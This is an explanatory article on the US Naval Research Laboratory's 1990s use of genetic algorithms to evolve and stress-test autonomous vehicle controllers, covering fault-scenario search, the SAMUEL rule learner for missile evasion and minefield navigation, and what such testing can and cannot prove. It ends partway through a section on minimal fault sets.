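# Genetic algorithm testing of intelligent military controllers: the Naval Research Laboratory's work in the 1990s and what followed

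## How a search can test a controller

Genetic algorithm testing looks for ways the software that steers an autonomous vehicle can fail. Engineers have traditionally chosen the test cases themselves, but in the early 1990s Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) used an algorithm to choose them. Their 1993 paper, *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, describes running the software in a simulated vehicle, deliberately breaking parts of that vehicle, and using the results to select which faults to try next. Over many rounds, the algorithm finds which combinations of faults cause problems.

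### A landing with two faults

As a small unmanned aircraft comes in to land, its controller software reads the altimeter, airspeed sensor and position fix, and sets the throttle, rudder and elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose). For testing, a simulator replaces the real aircraft. This program calculates how the aircraft would move after each command and sends the controller the resulting sensor readings. The controller runs as it would in flight, but a crash doesn't destroy an aircraft.

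A fault is a malfunction that the tester deliberately puts into the simulated aircraft, not the controller, to see whether the controller can handle it. Suppose the altimeter reads five metres too high. The controller starts to raise the nose late, then pulls up sharply, and the aircraft lands with a bump. If instead the elevator responds slowly, the controller starts the pull-up at the right height, but the nose comes up a little late and the aircraft again lands with a bump. With both faults in the same flight, the pull-up starts late and takes too long, and the aircraft hits the runway nose first. A tester who tried the faults only one at a time would miss this crash.

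A fault scenario is one complete test case. It specifies the starting conditions (height, speed and wind) and the faults that occur during the run, including how severe each fault is and when it begins.

### Why nobody can run every test

If combinations are what matter, the obvious plan is to run all of them. Say the aircraft has 20 possible faults and each comes in 5 severities. There are 190 ways to choose two faults out of 20, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of severity, which makes 4,750 cases. For three faults the sum is 1,140 × 125. At one minute per simulated landing:

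| Faults at once | Cases | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2 | 4,750 | 3.3 days |
| 3 | 142,500 | 99 days |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 5.8 years |

All of this assumes that every fault is present from the start and that the weather never changes. If each fault could begin at any of ten moments, the three-fault cases alone would take about 271 years, or 99 days with a thousand computers working in parallel. Varying the crosswinds would add still more cases.

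The problem of having too many cases to test is older than autonomous vehicles. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, described a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A vehicle test takes far longer. When engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested the fault protection of the Dawn asteroid probe, each run on their test equipment took about two hours, so they could complete about 360 runs in a month.

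### Choosing by hand or by chance

A person or a program therefore has to choose which tests to run. An expert knows which faults tend to occur, which parts of the design looked weak in review, and which cases are physically impossible. But *Automated Test Case Selection for Flight Systems using Genetic Algorithms*, by Barltrop, Clement and colleagues at JPL, points out that the expert's assumptions also shape the tests. An engineer who has never thought about the altimeter and the elevator together will not write a test that combines them, and may well have left the same gap in the design.

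Random sampling has no such blind spot, but it is slow to find rare failures. If ten of the 142,500 three-fault cases crash the aircraft, finding the first one at random will take about 13,000 runs on average, or nine days of simulation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the approach becomes unworkable when failures are rare enough. Random sampling also makes no use of earlier results. A very hard landing suggests that a similar case may end worse, but the sampler ignores this when it draws the next case.

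A guided search uses the results of earlier scenarios to choose which ones to try next. A genetic algorithm is one kind of guided search. It requires no knowledge of the controller's inner workings, only a way to run a scenario and give the result a numerical score.

### One generation of the algorithm

The search starts with a population of scenarios, usually random ones. Barltrop and colleagues used 15 scenarios. One pass through the steps below, called a generation, turns this population into the next.

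The simulator runs every scenario, and a fitness function turns each result into a number. A high score marks a result that interests the tester, usually because it is bad for the aircraft. For the landing, the score might run from 0 for a normal touchdown to 100 for a crash, with hard or crooked landings in between. The algorithm needs these in-between values. If the score recorded only "crash" or "no crash", nearly every scenario in the first population would get a zero, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing among them. For Dawn, the engineers added up warning signs, such as whether the probe had detected the fault and whether it had overrun its resources, weighting each by hand. Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026), in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, compare each run with one in which nothing went wrong, so that a mission the vehicle barely completes scores differently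 from a clean one.

*Selection.* Next the algorithm picks parents, with a bias towards high scores. An early method made each scenario's chance of selection proportional to its score. This easily goes wrong. If one scenario scores 100 and four others score 1 each, the first is chosen in 96% of draws, and if all the scores are close together, the choice is almost random. Barltrop and colleagues used tournaments instead. The algorithm draws a few scenarios at random, a third of the population by their rule of thumb, and the best one becomes a parent. Selection then depends only on how the scenarios rank, and larger tournaments favour the top ones more strongly.

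*Crossover* swaps parts between two parents. Suppose one landing scenario combines the high-reading altimeter with a noisy airspeed sensor and scores 40, and another combines a weak rudder with the slow elevator and scores 45. The algorithm cuts each list of faults in the middle and joins the first half of one to the second half of the other. One of the children now has the altimeter fault and the slow elevator, the pair that crashes the aircraft. The algorithm produced this pair by combining parts of two scenarios that had each done some damage, without an engineer suggesting it or any explanation of why it might work.

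The algorithm then mutates some of the children by making small random changes to them. The elevator fault might begin four seconds earlier, or go from severity 2 to severity 3. Mutation mostly produces scenarios close to an existing one, whereas crossover makes large changes. Mutation can also add a fault that no member of the population had.

*Replacement.* The children replace some or all of the old population, the simulator scores them, and the loop repeats. Textbook versions stop when the scores stop improving. Barltrop and colleagues planned to stop when time ran out, as most testing does. Their 360 runs a month would have allowed 24 generations of 15 scenarios each.

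Crossover and mutation can also produce impossible scenarios, such as a science instrument on Dawn failing during launch, before anyone has switched it on. Each test run took two hours, so the JPL engineers added a planning program that could reject such a scenario within tens of seconds, before it reached the test equipment.

The loop has changed little since the 1990s. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses tournament selection, crossover and mutation to search for failures in self-driving software, on simulators far richer than any available then.

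### Where the search gets stuck

A genetic algorithm may get stuck at a local optimum, a scenario that scores higher than any similar scenario but lower than the best one. For example, a strong crosswind with a weak rudder pushes the aircraft off the centreline and scores 60. Every small change to that scenario lowers the score, so the algorithm may settle there and miss the crash that a different pair of faults would cause, which scores 100. The Navy testers Davies, McMaster and Stark ran into this problem in 1994 when they evolved flight paths for a hostile interceptor attacking a fighter escort, as they describe in *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*. Their populations quickly settled on mediocre approaches and did not find the best attacking position in the time allowed. They blamed the way they had set up the problem, because much of the search had gone into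 discovering that an interceptor must get close to its target.

A genetic algorithm has little advantage over random sampling when a failure occurs only at one exact combination of settings and every neighbouring scenario looks normal, because scenarios close to the failure then score no higher than distant ones. Davies and colleagues call these needle-in-the-haystack problems.

A related problem is loss of diversity. High-scoring scenarios leave more offspring, so after some generations the population may consist of fifteen near-copies of one scenario, and crossover between them produces more near-copies. The replacement rule affects how fast this happens. When Davies and colleagues always discarded the lowest scorers, the search converged very rapidly, but it only refined scenarios it already had.

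A tester wants to find every way the controller can fail, so fifteen versions of the same crash are little more useful than one. Many other uses of genetic algorithms need only one good solution, such as a single good wing design. Barltrop and colleagues therefore used fitness sharing, which lowers a scenario's score according to how many similar scenarios the population already holds. This makes the search less likely to cluster around similar scenarios. Hickey and Vlahopoulos go further by making the search aim directly for varied test cases and an even spread over the kinds of failure.

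### Does guidance beat chance?

On Dawn, under favourable conditions, a genetic algorithm was better than random choice at finding the worst cases. The project's test engineers had already reduced the tests to a manageable number by allowing one fault per run and grouping the starting conditions into mission phases. They had then run every case in more or less random order, so Barltrop and colleagues could replay the search on recorded results. They ran the genetic algorithm 1,000 times and counted how many tests it needed to reach each of the four worst cases. It did no better than random choice for the first 15 tests, because its first population was random, but did better after that.

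The comparison supports using an algorithm within a space that experts have already narrowed. It is much weaker evidence for using one to search the whole space, and the paper credits the combination of expert narrowing and algorithm. Hickey and Vlahopoulos also report finding many more failure-causing conditions in a simulated convoy of Army vehicles than random fault injection did.

Comparisons with human testers are rarer. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), half of the engineers surveyed found the scenarios from a search more challenging than their usual hand-made tests, which is an encouraging but mixed result.

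### What a failure proves, and what its absence proves

When a search finds a failure, the tester has a scenario to run again. This is the method's great strength, because the scenario demonstrates that the controller can crash the simulated aircraft. But as Dijkstra observed, testing can show that bugs are present, never that they are absent.

The algorithm looks for high scores, which can come from mistakes in the scoring as well as faults in the controller. In a two-week trial on Dawn's test equipment, Barltrop and colleagues traced several of the scenario features their search had singled out to a bug in the script that judged the probe's radio link, and others to an overly strict check on where the probe pointed relative to the Sun. Both flaws were in the test equipment. The same test also did not always give the same result, so the engineers reran the cases they suspected.

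A failure in simulation is a strong reason to investigate, but it has to be confirmed in a real test because the simulator may not match the world. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports field tests of six failures found in simulations of small drones. Four were reproduced. The other two were not, because the drones' geofence and failsafe functions behaved differently in simulation and in reality.

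Finding a failure also doesn't show how often it would happen. If three independent faults each occur once in a thousand flights, all three will occur together once in a billion flights. The search will report a crash that requires all three as readily as one that would happen every week, unless the tester includes likelihood in the score.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, and here random sampling has an advantage. If 299 scenarios, drawn at random in the proportions in which they occur in service, all pass, the tester has decent grounds for believing that the true failure rate is below one in a hundred, because at that rate all 299 would pass only about 5% of the time. (Corso and colleagues give a more cautious general bound, 2exp(−2Np²) for N clean runs and a failure rate of p, which would require about 18,400 runs in the same case.) Ruling out a rate of one in a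 million in the same way takes about three million clean runs. A genetic algorithm gives no such figure however long it runs, because it does not draw scenarios in the proportions in which they occur. If it finds no failures, the controller may be sound, but it is also possible that the population settled in the wrong region of scenarios, that the score did not distinguish scenarios closer to failure from the rest, or that the simulator left out the physics that matters.

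Sorokin and colleagues ran the same driving scenarios in a simple, fast simulator and a detailed, slow one. The two simulators gave the same result on whether the car failed in 78.5% of scenarios for one self-driving system and 62.3% for another. Most of the disagreements were failures that the simple simulator missed. In a test where a slower car cuts in ahead of the self-driving one, a genetic search in the simple simulator tried about 600 scenarios in each of six runs and found no failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. The same search in the detailed simulator tried about half as many scenarios and found between 59 and 182 failures per run.

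## Learning to evade missiles in simulation, 1988 to 1992

NRL's fault search grew out of earlier machine-learning work, in which the same researchers used genetic algorithms to evolve controllers for planes that had to dodge missiles and underwater vehicles that had to cross minefields. They worked at the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence, which NRL created in 1981, according to its own history, *A Timeline of NRL's Autonomous Systems Research* (2011). John Grefenstette had already written GENESIS, a general-purpose genetic algorithm. Kenneth De Jong, a co-author of the later testing work, had analysed the behaviour of such algorithms in his 1975 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan. Grefenstette, Connie Loggia Ramsey and Alan Schultz built SAMUEL, a system that evolves sets of if-then rules for steering a simulated vehicle.

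At the time, engineers who wanted a computer to make expert decisions had to get the rules from human experts, a step so slow that it was called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Other learning methods needed either many worked examples or a complete theory of the task, and many tactical problems had neither. Engineers could still write some rules, try them in a simulator, see what went wrong and amend them. Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) set out to automate that loop in *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*. They kept the learning in a simulator because mistakes with real aircraft are expensive or dangerous.

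### The missile problem

The chase takes place in two dimensions. A missile steers towards the plane's predicted position. It starts out faster than the plane but loses speed as it manoeuvres, and below a certain speed it drops out of the sky. The plane can turn more tightly, so it may escape if it keeps the missile turning long enough.

Six sensors measure the plane's turning rate, the time since detection, and the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed. The readings are coarse, with distance in steps of 100 units and bearing in the twelve directions of a clock face. Even so, they can form more than 25 million combinations, far too many for anyone to write a rule for each. At each time step, the controller chooses only a turning rate, from nine settings that range from 180 degrees one way to 180 degrees the other.

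An episode begins when the plane detects the missile and ends when the missile hits or runs out of speed. SAMUEL receives a payoff only at the end. The payoff is 1,000 if the plane escapes. If the missile hits, the payoff is 10 for each second the plane survived, for a total between 10 and 200. These small payoffs serve the same purpose as the in-between scores in the landing example. SAMUEL starts with no information about how the missile steers and receives no feedback on which turn was the mistake.

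### How SAMUEL works

SAMUEL stands for Strategy Acquisition Method Using Empirical Learning. The name also honours Art Samuel, a machine learning pioneer who worked on checkers. The system consists of the simulated world, an interpreter that steers the plane using a set of rules, and a genetic algorithm that produces new rule sets.

One of the rules that Grefenstette and colleagues print comes out like this in words:

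> If the plane's turning rate is between 0 and 45 degrees, 4 to 14 seconds have passed since detection, the missile is 500 to 1,400 units away, its speed is between 50 and 850, and its heading is at most 30 degrees off the plane on one side or 90 degrees on the other, then set the turning rate to 90 degrees.

The rule has no condition on bearing, so it applies whichever side the missile comes from. Its strength, here 750, is a forecast of the payoff. The researchers chose this readable form so that people could add their existing knowledge and understand the resulting rules.

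At each time step the interpreter counts how many of each rule's conditions fit the current readings, and keeps the rules with the highest count. If no rule fits completely, the closest ones apply, so the plane always has an instruction. When the remaining rules recommend different turns, each turn gets the strength of the strongest rule that recommends it, and the interpreter picks one at random, with chances proportional to those strengths. Suppose two rules with strengths 750 and 300 recommend a hard left, and one with strength 250 recommends a soft right. The interpreter picks the hard left three times out of four. The rule with strength 300 does not affect the odds, so many weak rules for one turn cannot outweigh a strong rule for another.

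When the episode ends, SAMUEL updates every rule that recommended a turn the plane actually made. For each rule it keeps a running estimate of the mean payoff, μ, and of the variance, v. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023), in *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write the updates as follows, where P is the payoff and c the learning rate:

- new μ = (1 − c) × μ + c × P
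- new v = (1 − c) × v + c × (μ − P)²
- strength = μ − √v

The 1990 experiments set c to 0.01, so an escape raises a mean of 500 to 505, and a hit after ten seconds lowers it to 496. Subtracting the standard deviation, √v, favours reliable rules. If a rule leads to an escape in 80% of episodes and to a payoff of 50 in the rest, its mean is 810 and its standard deviation 380, so its strength settles near 430. If it leads to an escape in only half of them, its mean is 525 but its strength is only 50.

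Bishop and colleagues find it odd that all the rules active in an episode get the same credit, regardless of when they acted. A turn that evaded the missile earns as much credit as a pointless turn a few seconds later. This flaw probably matters less here than in a task with rewards along the way, because the missile problem has only one payoff. SAMUEL also assigns credit through the genetic algorithm, which scores whole rule sets, so a set with a harmful rule tends to score badly and leave fewer offspring, as Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette explain in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011).

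The genetic algorithm follows the same steps as in the landing example, except that each member of the population is a complete rule set instead of a test case. The 1990 population had 100 rule sets of up to 32 rules. Each rule set flew 20 episodes from random starting positions, and its fitness was its average payoff minus a baseline that tracked one standard deviation below the population's mean. Rule sets below the baseline left no offspring.

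Every rule set began with nine rules, one for each turning rate, and all nine applied in every situation. The plane therefore wandered at random and sometimes escaped by luck. After such an escape, an operator called SPECIALIZE took a general rule that had been active and added a narrower version, whose conditions covered about half of each sensor's range around the readings at that moment. For example, if the plane had turned 90 degrees with the missile 500 units away, the new rule recommended that turn for distances between 300 and 1,000 units.

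Crossover divided the rules of two parents between two children. It kept each rule whole and was designed to keep together rules that had fired one after another during an escape. Mutation randomly changed a rule's condition or the turn it specified.

Each generation required 2,000 simulated chases, so a run of 200 generations required 400,000. The laboratory had a parallel computer with 128 processors, which could test the whole population at once.

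### How well it worked

The clearest success rates are in Schultz and Grefenstette's August 1992 conference paper, *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*. Averaged over 20 runs, the random starting rules evaded the missile about 31% of the time, and the rules after 50 generations did so about 82% of the time. In those runs the missile always started at the same distance and speed, but from a random direction. The 1990 paper shows its results as curves and gives hardly any percentages in the text. Bishop and colleagues put the success rate in the 1990 experiments at 80% or more whenever SAMUEL was tested under the same conditions it had trained in.

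Two of the 1990 experiments tested the genetic algorithm itself. SAMUEL performed significantly worse throughout the run with crossover switched off, so recombining rule sets improved performance beyond what mutation and selection achieved alone.

The other experiment compared ways of dividing a fixed total of 2,000 episodes per generation among rule sets. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette had argued in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* (1988) that it can be more efficient to test many candidates roughly than a few carefully. The results with SAMUEL supported this only in part. Twenty rule sets with 100 episodes each improved quickly and then levelled off, as the small population converged. Five hundred rule sets with 4 episodes each started slowly, because crossover needed records of successful escapes, which were scarce early on, but they eventually caught up with 100 rule sets at 20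 episodes each. The researchers used the 100-by-20 split from then on.

### When the simulator differs from the world

In 1990, Grefenstette and colleagues mainly studied how rules evolved in a simulator would perform outside it. They trained the rules in one version of the simulator and tested them in another, called the target environment, which stood in for the real world. This allowed them to change one thing at a time. Every ten generations they took the top fifth of the population, ran each of those rule sets through 100 more training episodes, and tested the best one for 100 episodes in the target environment. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

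The researchers first varied the starting conditions. With fixed starts, the missile always began 1,000 units away, aimed straight at the plane, at a speed of 700. With varied starts, the distance ranged from 800 to 1,200, the speed from 560 to 840, and the aim could be off by up to 72 degrees. The direction of approach was random in both cases.

They then tested the sensors with and without noise. In the noisy version, each of the four readings about the missile had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of that sensor's range. For example, if the missile's true heading was 66 degrees and the error was 22, the sensor showed 90 after rounding. Both versions used varied starts.

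The results below use Bishop and colleagues' figure where the conditions matched, and the 1990 paper's own descriptions elsewhere:

| Training | Target environment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starts | Fixed starts | 80% or more |
| Fixed starts | Varied starts | Much lower |
| Varied starts | Varied starts | 80% or more |
| Varied starts | Fixed starts | Lower early in training; slightly below the fixed-start rules at the end |
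| Clean sensors | Clean sensors | 80% or more |
| Clean sensors | Noisy sensors | Poor |
| Noisy sensors | Noisy sensors | 80% or more |
| Noisy sensors | Clean sensors | No significant loss |

Training under conditions that were too easy did far more harm than training under conditions that were too varied. In an example from Grefenstette and colleagues, if the missile always starts at the same speed, "wait three steps, then turn hard right" may be an excellent rule, but it depends on timing and fails when a missile arrives faster or slower. Varying the starting conditions removes the regularity that such a rule relies on.

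To examine the decline in more detail, the researchers tested the best rule set from each run in 21 target environments, ranging in steps from fixed starts to fully varied ones, with 200 episodes in each. Rules trained with fixed starts succeeded steadily less often as the starts became more varied, while rules trained with varied starts did well across the whole range.

The researchers concluded that the training simulator should match the target as closely as possible and, where it can't, should err on the side of being too irregular rather than too regular. They noted that this "places a burden on the simulation designer to avoid unintended regularities", which is hard because designers can't remove regularities they don't know about.

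Accounts differ on how badly the mismatched rules performed. Bishop and colleagues describe SAMUEL as fairly robust even when it trained with clean sensors and flew with noisy ones, but the original paper reports that the rules did "quite poorly" in the same experiment.

The 1990 advice about noise became widely accepted in robotics, and *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998) repeats it as the outcome of several studies. It is a sensible default, but it has known exceptions. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2003), also from NRL, cites a study by Jakobi and colleagues in which unreasonably high noise did harm too, because the evolved controllers could come to depend on it. *Shhh! Less Noise Makes for Better AI* reports that researchers at MIT, Harvard and Yale have found cases in which agents trained with little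 noise did better in a noisy test than agents trained in the noise.

The 1990 experiments were also limited because both "worlds" were versions of one simple simulator and differed only in ways the researchers had chosen, whereas real equipment differs from a simulator in unplanned ways. In *Learning Action Models as Reactive Behaviors* (1993), Schultz and Grefenstette listed some of these differences for their next project, running evolved rules on a wheeled robot, the Nomad 200. Their simulator did not properly model delays in communication and processing, and it left out some of the sensors' irregular behaviour.

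Moriarty and colleagues report that SAMUEL performed well on robot tasks. On a task of reaching a goal without hitting obstacles, it started from hand-written rules that succeeded 70% of the time and reached 93.5% after 50 generations. On a task of herding a second robot into a "pasture", its success rate rose from 27% to 86% in 250 generations. SAMUEL learned the rules in simulation, and the researchers then tested them on real robots. However, the survey by Moriarty and colleagues gives only one set of figures for each task and does not separate simulated runs from real ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how much performance the rules lost when moved to real robots.

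In 1992, Grefenstette and Ramsey also tried a different remedy for mismatch between the simulator and the vehicle's environment. In this method, called anytime learning, the simulator keeps running while the vehicle operates. When the vehicle's experience shows that the simulator is wrong, a monitor corrects it and the genetic algorithm starts again on the corrected version.

### A vehicle in a minefield

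In their 1992 study, Schultz and Grefenstette extended SAMUEL to other vehicles. In the main experiment, a small autonomous submarine started in front of a field of 25 randomly placed mines, with a goal somewhere on the far side. The submarine had to come within 50 units of the goal before its fuel ran out, without touching a mine.

The vehicle's sonar had seven cells, each covering 10 degrees, and could detect objects up to 200 units away. The readings were noisy, and the sonar occasionally missed a mine or showed one that wasn't there. Other sensors gave the distance and direction of the goal and the vehicle's speed and turning rate. At each step the controller chose one of 13 turning rates and one of 9 speeds. Reaching the goal earned a payoff of 1. A vehicle that failed earned 50 / (50 + its distance from the goal), so one that hit a mine 200 units short of the goal got 0.2.

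Random steering had worked as a starting point against the missile, because the plane sometimes escaped by luck. But random steering never got the submarine through the minefield, so SPECIALIZE had no successes to build on. Schultz and Grefenstette therefore wrote a few starting rules by hand. If the goal was roughly ahead and the middle sonar cell was clear, the submarine went straight on. If something was in front, it turned hard, and if the goal was to one side, it turned towards the goal. Its speed was random. With these rules, the submarine reached the goal in 8 episodes out of 100.

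The 1992 version of SAMUEL also had more ways to change a rule. It could change a condition by the smallest possible step, widen a rule that had almost matched the situation during a success, merge two strong rules that recommended the same action, or delete a rule that was weak or idle. Every operator except deletion worked on a copy, so the original rule stayed in the set and competed with its altered version, which made it safe to try many changes even though most would be bad.

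After 100 generations the success rate was 96%, averaged over ten runs. Schultz and Grefenstette then took the best rule set, stopped the learning, and tried it in minefields unlike those it had trained in:

| Minefield | Starting rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mines | 8% | 96% |
| 25 drifting mines | 1% | 91% |
| 50 mines | 1% | 46% |
| 50 drifting mines | 0% | 41% |

Drifting mines made little difference because the rules responded only to the current sensor readings at each step and never planned a path. Doubling the number of mines cut the success rate by more than half, which the researchers attributed partly to the coarse, noisy sonar.

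The rise from 8% to 96% shows that SAMUEL could learn the task, but not that evolved rules were better than the best an engineer could write. The starting rules were only meant to produce a few successes, and the study did not include a carefully built controller for comparison.

The paper also has results for two other tasks. In a dogfight with an enemy plane, SAMUEL's success rate rose from about 40% with random rules to 83% after 50 generations. In following a moving target without being noticed, its success rate rose from 22% with simple hand-written rules to 72%. The enemy plane followed fixed rules; experiments with opponents that also learn came later in the decade.

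### From good behaviour to bad

The 96% is an average, and a controller with a high average can still have serious weaknesses. This one failed in about 4% of minefields, and the average doesn't show what those failures had in common.

SAMUEL was also poorly suited to fixing rare failures. If a dangerous arrangement of mines occurs once in a thousand episodes, a rule set tested on 20 episodes has about a 2% chance of meeting it, so its score will rarely reflect how it handles that arrangement. Moriarty and colleagues note that evolutionary learning in general may also lose the right response to a rare situation after finding it, because mutations that damage the response barely affect the score and selection does not remove them.

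Finding these failures requires a deliberate search, and SAMUEL already had the simulator and genetic algorithm needed for one. SAMUEL had evolved rules using random situations. For testing, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong kept the controller fixed and evolved the situations, including the faults. NRL's timeline calls this work "adaptive testing".

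## The search for fault combinations, 1992 to 1997

Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong presented their fault search in June 1992, at a Washington symposium on autonomous underwater vehicles. Their seven-page paper was called *Adaptive Testing of Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. A six-page article followed in the magazine *IEEE Expert* in 1993, and a handbook chapter called *Learning to Break Things* in 1997. Wiley (1993), in *Information Technology Division Technical Paper Abstracts*, reprints the abstract of the 1992 paper. That abstract and the 1993 article's abstract make the team's aims clear, but they contain no numerical results, scoring formula or description of how the team coded a fault.

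The team expected autonomous vehicles to need elaborate controllers, because the software would have to keep a vehicle performing after parts of it had broken, and they expected such controllers to be hard to test. They therefore searched for combinations of faults that led to "noteworthy performance", whether good or bad, for example a controller coping with eight faults or failing because of one small one.

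### The controller they tried to break

The controller in the 1992 paper used subsumption rather than a rule set like those SAMUEL evolved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced subsumption at MIT in the 1980s. A subsumption controller is a stack of simple behaviours that all run at once. Each behaviour reads the sensors it needs and issues its own commands, and a higher behaviour can override a lower one. No central program models the world and plans from that model.

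In the landing example, the lowest layer might keep the aircraft's wings level and the next might hold the descent path. Above them, one layer might line the aircraft up with the runway and another might break off the landing if the aircraft sinks too early.

Schultz and Grefenstette compared reactive and planning controllers in their August 1992 paper. A reactive controller, which responds directly to its current sensor readings, is fast and always has some action available. But it can't reason far ahead, so it occasionally gets into situations it can't resolve. A planning controller can look ahead, but it is slower and usually needs a model of its surroundings. They thought a robust vehicle would need both.

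Faults are hard for a stack of reactive layers to handle. If the altimeter reads too high, the layer that raises the nose acts late, while the layer that keeps the wings level still works correctly. Nothing compares the altimeter with the other sensors unless somebody has written a layer to do so. What the aircraft does next depends on which layer overrides which, and when, and this is difficult to work out by reading the code. Engineers who built larger subsumption controllers complained that even a small change to the vehicle could force them to redesign the whole controller, and a fault such as a slow elevator changes the vehicle in mid-flight.

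It isn't clear from the abstracts which vehicle the team simulated. The symposium suggests a submarine, but the 1992 abstract refers only to "an autonomous vehicle", and the same laboratory was also simulating aircraft and robots. The type of vehicle matters because its simulator limits which faults a tester can try. In Schultz and Grefenstette's minefield simulator, for example, the submarine moved in two dimensions and the controller set its speed and turning rate directly. The simulated submarine had no fins, so a tester could have made its sonar fail but couldn't have jammed a fin.

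### Writing a fault scenario down

A genetic algorithm needs each scenario in a form that crossover can divide and mutation can alter. The simplest is a row of yes-or-no entries, one for each fault, with every chosen fault present from the start. Ten faults then give only 1,024 scenarios. At one minute each, a computer could run them all in about 17 hours, so a genetic algorithm would be unnecessary.

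The number of possible scenarios grows quickly once faults have severities and starting times. If each of the ten faults can be absent, or present at one of five severities and starting at one of ten times, it has 51 possible settings. Together, the ten faults allow 51¹⁰ scenarios, or about 10¹⁷.

Starting times cause a further problem when the search combines faults. Suppose one fault begins 40 seconds into the landing, just as the aircraft should raise its nose, and causes a crash. Crossover then adds a second fault that slows the aircraft, so it reaches the same point several seconds later. The first fault now begins too early and may do much less damage.

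A trigger condition avoids this by tying the fault to what the vehicle is doing. The altimeter fault might begin when the aircraft is between 10 and 15 metres above the runway, however long it took to get there. NRL already had a notation that would have suited this, since the conditions in SAMUEL's rules were upper and lower limits on sensor readings. A fault could take the same form:

> If the height is between 10 and 15 metres and the airspeed is between 25 and 30 metres per second, then make the altimeter read five metres too high.

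This rule is an illustration. The abstracts leave open whether the team's faults had triggers, starting times, or neither.

Triggers make the search space far larger. In the minefield simulator, the speed sensor had 9 possible values, which allow 45 ranges, and the distance to the goal had 16, which allow 136. The bearing had 12 values arranged in a circle, and Schultz and Grefenstette let a range wrap around, so that "11 to 1" covered 11, 12 and 1 o'clock. That gives 144 pairs of limits. A fault with a condition on all three sensors could have 881,280 triggers. With 20 faults at 5 severities, as in the landing example, the 100 single-fault cases would become about 88 million, and running them would take 168 years instead of 1 hour 40 minutes. Many of those triggers would start the fault at the same moment and so have the same effect, but a tester can't easily tell in advance which ones.

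Triggers can also produce faults with implausibly bad timing. A real altimeter rarely fails at exactly the most dangerous height, so a designer might reasonably dismiss a crash that depends on that coincidence. The timing is more plausible if something that happens at that height causes the failure, as when lowering the landing gear disturbs the airflow around a pressure sensor.

Even the order of the faults in the row can affect what the search finds. Suppose there are ten faults and crossover cuts the row at one of the nine places between them. If one parent has only fault 1 and the other has only fault 10, every cut brings the two faults together in one of the children. If one has only fault 1 and the other only fault 2, just one cut in nine does. Adjacent faults are easier to keep together, though. Once a scenario contains faults 1 and 2, eight cuts in nine leave them together, but every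 cut separates faults 1 and 10, so that pair survives only if the other parent supplies the missing fault.

So a tester who lists the altimeter next to the elevator makes a combination of faults in the two harder to find and easier to keep, perhaps unintentionally. Uniform crossover removes this dependence on list order by deciding separately for each fault which parent it comes from. Any two faults from different parents then have a 50% chance of ending up together in one of the children, wherever they are listed.

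In 1992 De Jong and William Spears published a theoretical analysis of crossover with more than the usual one or two cuts. According to its abstract in Wiley, several recent experiments had shown benefits from the additional cuts. The testing abstracts do not give the fault search's type of crossover, population size or number of generations.

SAMUEL's settings are a poor guide to the missing settings for the fault search because the two searches score different things. Each rule set was tested over 20 episodes because it has to do well on average. A fault scenario includes its own starting conditions, so one run is enough to score it if the simulator has no randomness. A search with 100 scenarios in each of 100 generations would then need 10,000 runs, or about a week at one minute per run. Running each scenario 20 times would raise that to 200,000 runs, or about 20 weeks.

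### The fewest faults that cause trouble

Schultz and colleagues used the method for two searches, one of them for a minimal set of faults that degraded the vehicle's performance.

A set of faults is minimal if the vehicle performs acceptably again when the tester removes any one of them. A minimal set isn't always the one with the fewest faults. Suppose a jammed rudder is enough to crash the aircraft, and so is the high-reading altimeter together with the slow elevator. Both sets are minimal, although the first has one fault and the second has two.

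Such a set gives a designer something specific to repair. When an aircraft crashes with seven faults active, it is hard to know which of them mattered. But if it crashes with two and lands safely with either one alone, the combination caused the crash, and the designer can prevent it by dealing with either fault. The designer could add a second altimeter, for example, or have the controller begin its pull-up sooner when the elevator responds slowly.

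In safety engineering, a minimal combination of failures that brings down a system was already called a minimal cut set. Engineers traditionally worked these sets out from diagrams of how the system depended on its parts. A simulator search runs the actual controller, so it can also find combinations that depend on the software's timing, which an engineer may not have included in the diagram.

Small sets are often more likely, too, because every additional independent fault makes a scenario rarer.

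Before the search begins, the tester has to define degraded performance. The sensible comparison is with a fault-free run from the same starting conditions. SAMUEL's best minefield controller failed in about 4% of minefields even without faults. Without this comparison, a search that also varied the minefield could select one of these and return an empty set as the smallest harmful set of faults.

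The tester can measure the performance loss by subtracting the score of the run with faults from the score of a fault-free run. For example, if a broken sonar cell cuts the submarine's payoff in the minefield task from 1 to 0.2, the loss is 0.8.

The fitness function must then reward a large loss and a small number of faults at the same time. Here is an invented formula for a vehicle with ten possible faults:

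fitness = performance loss + w × (1 − number of faults / 10)

The loss runs from 0 to 1, and the weight w expresses how much the tester cares about keeping the set small. The table applies the formula to three scenarios.

| Scenario | Performance loss | Fitness at w = 0.5 | Fitness at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One fault | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Five faults | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

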